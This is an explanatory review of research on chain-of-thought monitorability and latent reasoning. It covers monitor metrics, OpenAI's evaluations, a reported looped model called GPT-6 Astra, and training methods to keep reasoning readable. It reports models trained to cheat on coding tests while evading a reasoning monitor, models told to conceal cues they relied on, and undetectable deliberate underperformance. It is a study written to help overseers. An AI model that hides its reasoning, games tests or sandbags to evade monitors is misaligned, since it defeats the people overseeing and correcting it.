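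### What a faithful latent trace would require

A decoded thought explains an answer only if its content is readable, the model uses it, and changing the content changes the answer in the way the content predicts. The last requirement is the strictest because many edits will change the answer somehow, including those that simply break the computation.

In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, one latent position decodes to 30, the minutes she spent on crosswords. A researcher could run a second version with five crosswords, take the hidden state that decodes to 50, and substitute it for the original state in the first run, leaving the question unchanged. If the model adds this number to the 40 minutes of sudoku, it should now answer 90. An answer of 70 would mean that the model didn't depend on that state or had another route to the result. An answer of 83 would mean that the state affects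 the answer but that "30" is a poor description of what it does.

The reverse test, which is just as useful, is to transplant a thought that also decodes to 30 but comes from an unrelated problem. The answer should stay at 70. If it changes, the thought contains something the readout missed, which could be worse for someone relying on the trace than a thought they can't read at all.

Existing studies provide part of the evidence. Dilgren and Wiegreffe showed that decoded results change correctly with the question, and Aswal and colleagues that a whole set of thoughts can carry an answer from one problem to another. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also describe a 2025 blog post by Cywiński and colleagues, who found that in three-step problems a Llama CODI model stores its first two results in the third and fifth thoughts. Patching those hidden states confirmed that the model's answer depended on those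 results.

These tests should cover wrong answers as well as right ones, since a reader most needs the trace when the model has made a mistake. Dilgren and Wiegreffe confirmed the fewest steps when the model's answer was wrong.

LOTUS would be well suited to the full test because each block is assigned a fixed step. In the James problem, replacing the block that reads 3 × 60 = 180 with one that reads 3 × 50 = 150 should lower the answer from 540 to 450. The later blocks would have to be recomputed from the edited one, because otherwise they would still contain 540 and could pass it to the answer.

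## What does oversight lose when reasoning leaves the text?

People who oversee an AI model can watch what it does, such as the commands it runs and the answers it gives, and read the reasoning it writes. With a purely latent reasoner, they could see only its actions, unless someone can decode its hidden states. How much they would lose depends on how much they now learn from written reasoning, which is a lot but not everything. In 2026, written reasoning became less informative even in models that still reason in text.

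### Written reasoning already leaves things out

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether models mention a cue that affected their answer. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt presented the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it contained a condition the model should take into account. A second model, the monitor, read the reasoning and judged whether the first had relied on the cue.

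A model might have answered correctly without the cue, so the score allows for that:

score = (share of correct answers that the monitor flags) / (share that the cue must explain), capped at 1

Suppose a model gets a question right in one of four attempts without the cue and in three of four with it. At least two of the three correct answers must be due to the cue. If the monitor flags one of those three answers, the score is (1/3) / (2/3), or 50%.

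Six ordinary, non-looped models averaged between 67% and 77% over the eight tasks, but scores varied widely between tasks. When the researchers told the models to conceal the cue, scores were still 94% to 100% on legal judgments but only 28% to 49% on science questions. The score also doesn't account for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every answer would get 100%.

Training can make written reasoning far less informative than this. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems, rewarding it for passing visible tests and for getting past a monitor that read its reasoning. They picked a version that often cheated, meaning that it passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. It cheated on 86.3% of the problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those cases. They built this model to cheat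 undetected, so the figures don't describe ordinary models, but they show that a fluent chain-of-thought can be almost useless to a monitor.

### When a model has to write

The main reason to trust written reasoning despite these failures is that a model largely depends on it to solve hard problems. Korbak and colleagues argue that if a task needs a long chain of dependent steps, a standard transformer runs out of layers and has to pass the intermediate results through text. An overseer can then see at least the steps the model had to write out.

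In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini models difficult science questions with hints added. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. When using a hint required real computation, they followed it barely more often than expected by chance, and when they did follow it, they worked through it in their written reasoning.

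The argument has two limits. First, it covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and plenty of bad behaviour takes little reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts this in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that monitoring the chain-of-thought won't necessarily reveal harmful tendencies that don't depend on it. Monitoring can, however, track the extra capability that comes from written reasoning. Second, a task may force a model to write down a calculation but not its reason for doing the calculation.

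The argument fails altogether for a model like Coconut, because the hidden states it feeds back can carry the results of a task of any length. It partly holds for looped models, which run only a fixed number of extra rounds before producing each token.

The protection from monitoring written reasoning therefore covers roughly the tasks beyond a model's no-CoT capability, meaning what it can solve without writing intermediate steps. As that capability rises, more tasks become unprotected.

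### OpenAI's tests and their metric

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 monitorability evaluations covering 24 environments. They fall into three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions. Experts list these in advance, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
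- Outcome tests ask the monitor to predict a property of the result that can be checked separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The metric, which comes from the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, is called g-mean². It multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases that it clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Unlike the score that Wang and colleagues used, this one penalizes false alarms. Guan, Wang and colleagues released the code for the metric and most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so other developers can run the same tests.

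Monitors that read the chain-of-thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. That difference is the best available estimate of what oversight would lose if reasoning became fully latent and nobody could decode it. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and the two large reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI examined didn't make models noticeably harder to monitor.

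In one experiment, OpenAI trained a family of models with pretraining budgets that varied a hundredfold, gave them all the same reinforcement learning problems, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A larger model does more computation per token, so more of its thinking can happen in its hidden states. At matched capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, but it used more compute. A developer willing to use that extra compute could instead let the large model write more. That gives slightly better answers, but the small model is much easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by choosing the small model.

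This comes close to measuring what an overseer loses when computation moves out of the text at equal inference compute. But it moves the computation by changing the size of the model, and none of the models was built to reason in latent steps. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend.

Overseers can sometimes recover part of what a model left out. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about what they had done and let a monitor read the reasoning behind the replies. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. Showing the monitor only the replies helped less.

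### The case of GPT-6 Astra

These questions became urgent in September 2026, when the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth, also called looping. The report, which Hashim (2026) describes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, cited an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. "Neuralese" is a common name for reasoning in hidden states that people can't read.

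Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded with a string of expletives. Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring the chain-of-thought and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. OpenAI referred further questions to his post.

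That didn't fully reassure Greenblatt. Hashim explains that some critics object to even small steps in this direction. They want a norm that no company weakens monitorability to gain performance, and that norm is hard to restore once a leading company has broken it.

Pachocki co-wrote the warning, a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, companies file this report with the EU's AI Office.

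OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, confirmed that monitorability had fallen. On the standard tests, Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Three other findings matter here:

- Astra had much more control over its chain-of-thought. In tests of whether a model can follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, succeeded in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Low control is better for safety, because a model that can't shape its reasoning probably can't disguise it either.
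- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that without a chain-of-thought, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person around 30 minutes, by far the best result of any GPT model. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.
- If Astra deliberately underperformed on a test, OpenAI thought it would probably be unable to catch this reliably.

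Other results were more reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring covers both a model's reasoning and its actions, and in one set of tests a monitor of this kind always detected when Astra worked on a hidden maths problem alongside its main task. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, but also wrote that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident in its monitoring.

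| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source, through The Information | Pachocki didn't deny it |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | Stated by OpenAI, without the depth of either model |
| Astra is less monitorable than earlier models | OpenAI's system card | Confirmed by OpenAI's own tests |
| Recurrent depth caused the decline | Suspected by some critics | OpenAI researchers blame greater capability instead |

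The factor of two in depth is only a rough guide to how much more reasoning a model can do without writing. On a strictly serial problem, twice the depth allows about twice as many steps before the model has to write. On problems that a model can work on in parallel, the effect could be much larger. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula for finding paths in graphs, 40 layers are enough for 1,024 nodes and 80 for about a billion (author's own calculation). Trained models may never learn to use depth this well. But depth only limits what a model could do without writing, and better training can bring a model closer to that limit without adding layers.

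Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubted that looping had anything to do with the decline. He argued that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less often. He noted that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to perform about as well, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable because of this. This is a good explanation for short traces but a poorer one for the large rise in Astra's control over its reasoning, which shows up among traces of similar length.

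In *An Alien Mind*, published days after the release, Pachocki concluded that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and he named three causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. Second, models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining has made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

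Astra differs from Sol in its training data, reinforcement learning and capability, and probably in its architecture. Comparing the two can't show how much each change contributed.

### Why better pretraining can make a model quieter

OpenAI returned to the question of causes two months later in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), which examines four possible influences: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. The researchers measured two stand-ins for monitorability, no-CoT capability and control over the chain-of-thought.

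Better pretraining and some changes to the architecture improved one stand-in, what models could do without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase another, models' control over what they wrote. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The finding on control is a change from earlier in the year. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and presented this as good news for monitoring.

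The researchers measured pretraining by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and every developer tries to reduce it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Pachocki proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress that AI companies could use in shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

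In the post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, published on 5 December, draganover (2026) collects evidence that the lower a base model's perplexity, the more the finished model can do without writing its reasoning. The post argues that progress in pretraining therefore makes models harder to monitor, and that architectural changes such as looping can add to the effect. It calls on all the leading developers to follow OpenAI in publishing how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without a chain-of-thought.

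If this is right, reasoning can leave the text even if nobody builds a latent reasoner. As an ordinary transformer gets better at predicting text, it learns to do more in each pass, and overseers can no longer read the steps it stops writing out. The evidence is a correlation, though, and models with lower perplexity tend to be newer, larger and trained on more data. A larger model also does more arithmetic per token, and that extra compute may explain some of the gain in no-CoT capability.

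No-CoT capability is also an imperfect proxy for monitorability. It measures what a model can do when it is prevented from writing out its reasoning, while monitorability depends on how much reasoning the model leaves unwritten when it is free to write. A model that could solve a problem without writing may still write out every step because it learned to reason that way. Conversely, a model with little no-CoT capability might still leave out the one fact an overseer needs, such as the hint it relied on, because using a hint takes hardly any computation.

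Tests outside OpenAI point to a similar conclusion. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make models monitorable while testing new models for AISI before release. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Do loops themselves make a model harder to monitor?

Isolating the effect of latent computation requires changing it while keeping everything else the same. Wang and colleagues came closest to this by running two reasoning versions of Ouro with the usual four loops and also with six and eight. The weights stayed the same, so differences in training can't explain the results.

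On five of the eight tasks, extra loops hardly changed how well a monitor could detect the cue from the reasoning. On the other three, monitorability fell when the researchers told the model to conceal the cue. The table shows results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model under one such instruction. Each cell gives the figure for four loops, then eight.

| Task | Monitorability (%) | Correct answers (%) | Tokens written |
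|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 → 41.8 | 54.0 → 49.0 | 10,276 → 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8 → 23.6 | 52.4 → 59.3 | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4 → 43.6 | 64.2 → 56.7 | 7,693 → 8,033 |

The model wrote slightly more with eight loops, so shorter reasoning can't explain the decline. A change in accuracy can't explain it either, since accuracy fell on two tasks and rose on the third. Across all the tasks, both models and both kinds of concealment instruction, changes in monitorability had no significant correlation with changes in accuracy or length. In the examples Wang and colleagues examined, the model with more loops was more likely to leave the user's guess out of its reasoning or to treat it as a minor check.

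The experiment doesn't hold compute equal. Running eight loops instead of four takes about twice the computation for the same number of tokens. Over all eight tasks, computation rose 2.2-fold for the smaller model and 2.0-fold for the larger one (author's own calculation). A comparison at a fixed budget would have to give the four-loop model about twice as many tokens, and longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor. Ouro's developers also trained it with four loops, so running eight may disturb its behaviour in ways that wouldn't occur in a model built for eight. The logic task has only 50 questions, some of which the researchers had to exclude because the cue didn't help at every loop count.

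Their second comparison found no sign that looped models are harder to monitor in general. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, averaged 81.4% when it was not told to conceal the cue, higher than all six ordinary models. When told to conceal it, the model averaged 78.8%, while the ordinary models ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Wang and colleagues matched the models on parameters, layers or the number of layers run per token, but not on total compute. The models also come from different developers and learned from different data, which could hide an effect of looping or make one appear where there is none.

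Wang and colleagues also cite a September 2026 post by Kuhn and two co-authors, who found that monitoring was less robust for deep recurrent models than for ordinary ones in one setting. Results may therefore depend on how a model learned to use its loops.

None of these studies isolates the effect of latent reasoning at equal compute. Inference compute is nearly equal across OpenAI's family of models, but they differ in model size rather than in latent steps. The Ouro experiment does vary latent steps, but compute doubles. None of the studies tests models that reason purely in continuous thoughts. Most such models solve only school arithmetic or small logic puzzles, where there is little misbehaviour to monitor.

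### Can developers keep reasoning readable?

Pachocki is among those who think the danger is manageable. He replied to the Astra report that a modest increase in depth leaves most of the reasoning in text. Results from NVIDIA's looped model, Dory, give his claim some support, since even with four loops it wrote tens of thousands of tokens per attempt on office tasks. An overseer would have plenty to read, though nobody has tested whether the loops replaced the text that mattered.

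The reply depends on depth staying modest, which outsiders can check only if developers disclose it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure it, based on a definition by Google DeepMind researchers. Opaque serial depth is a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits it. Each loop adds to it, and a long run of continuous thoughts could raise it without any fixed limit. Redwood Research wants companies to share such information about their architectures. The measure would have detected a change like the one reported in Astra, but not the effect of better pretraining, which lets a model do more with the same depth.

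Overseers could instead read the model's hidden states. LOTUS shows that training can make latent steps on school arithmetic partly readable, although nobody has shown that the model's answers depend on the steps shown in the readout. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors trained directly on a network's internal activity.

In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima shows how easily such a monitor can look better than it is. She trained a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked the reward. She then trained linear probes on the hidden states after every loop to detect the leak. They detected it perfectly, but so did probes on the model before it was trained on the task and probes on the input alone. The leak was already visible in the input, so reading the loops added nothing. A monitor for latent reasoning has to beat controls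 like these before it can count as a replacement for text.

The third reply is that developers can train models to be monitorable. Anwar and colleagues start from the idea that a useful chain-of-thought should tell a reader something about the output that the question alone doesn't. For each question x, they sample several pairs of reasoning z and output o, and reward each pair by:

r = (1/|o|) [log p(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))]

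Here n is the number of pairs, |o| is the length of the output in tokens, and p is the model's own probability. Suppose there are four pairs, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three pairs. The average is 0.275, so the term in square brackets is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four pieces of reasoning, its own reasoning would give no information about it, and the reward would be 0.

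The training concentrates on the least informative traces. A model could also earn the reward by inventing a private code where odd phrases reliably lead to certain outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model when training changes the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning. The training never uses a monitor's verdict, so the model gets no practice at satisfying a particular monitor.

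They tested the method on the programming model that had learned to hide its cheating:

| Model | Cheating | Genuinely correct | Cheating caught | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With both the reward and the penalty, g-mean² rises from about 0.01 to 0.36, somewhat better than flipping a coin (author's own calculation). Undetected cheating falls from 85% of all answers to 17%, mostly because the model cheats less. The monitor still misses more than 60% of the cheating that remains.

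The method also restores some of the monitorability that a model loses when trained to write less. Anwar and colleagues first rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for short reasoning, which lowered its monitorability on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. They then applied the method, which recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings.

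*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also reports improvements from three other training methods, one of which rewards the model directly based on a monitor's judgment. The paper's two measures of monitorability generally rose, although they sometimes disagreed on individual tasks.

Both projects improve the text that a model writes. They might lead a model to write down steps it could do without text, which would help offset the effect of better pretraining. They don't make hidden steps readable, and if a model reasons in continuous thoughts before it answers, there is no written reasoning for them to improve. Neither project tested looped models or latent reasoners.

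Outsiders need to be able to tell whether developers' measures work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies develop and publish standard evaluations. It treats chain-of-thought monitoring as one of several layers of protection and warns that development choices could easily destroy it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks for access for outside researchers and four published indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much monitoring improves when monitors can read the reasoning. The last indicator would most directly show what oversight a company loses when it moves reasoning out of the text. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four.
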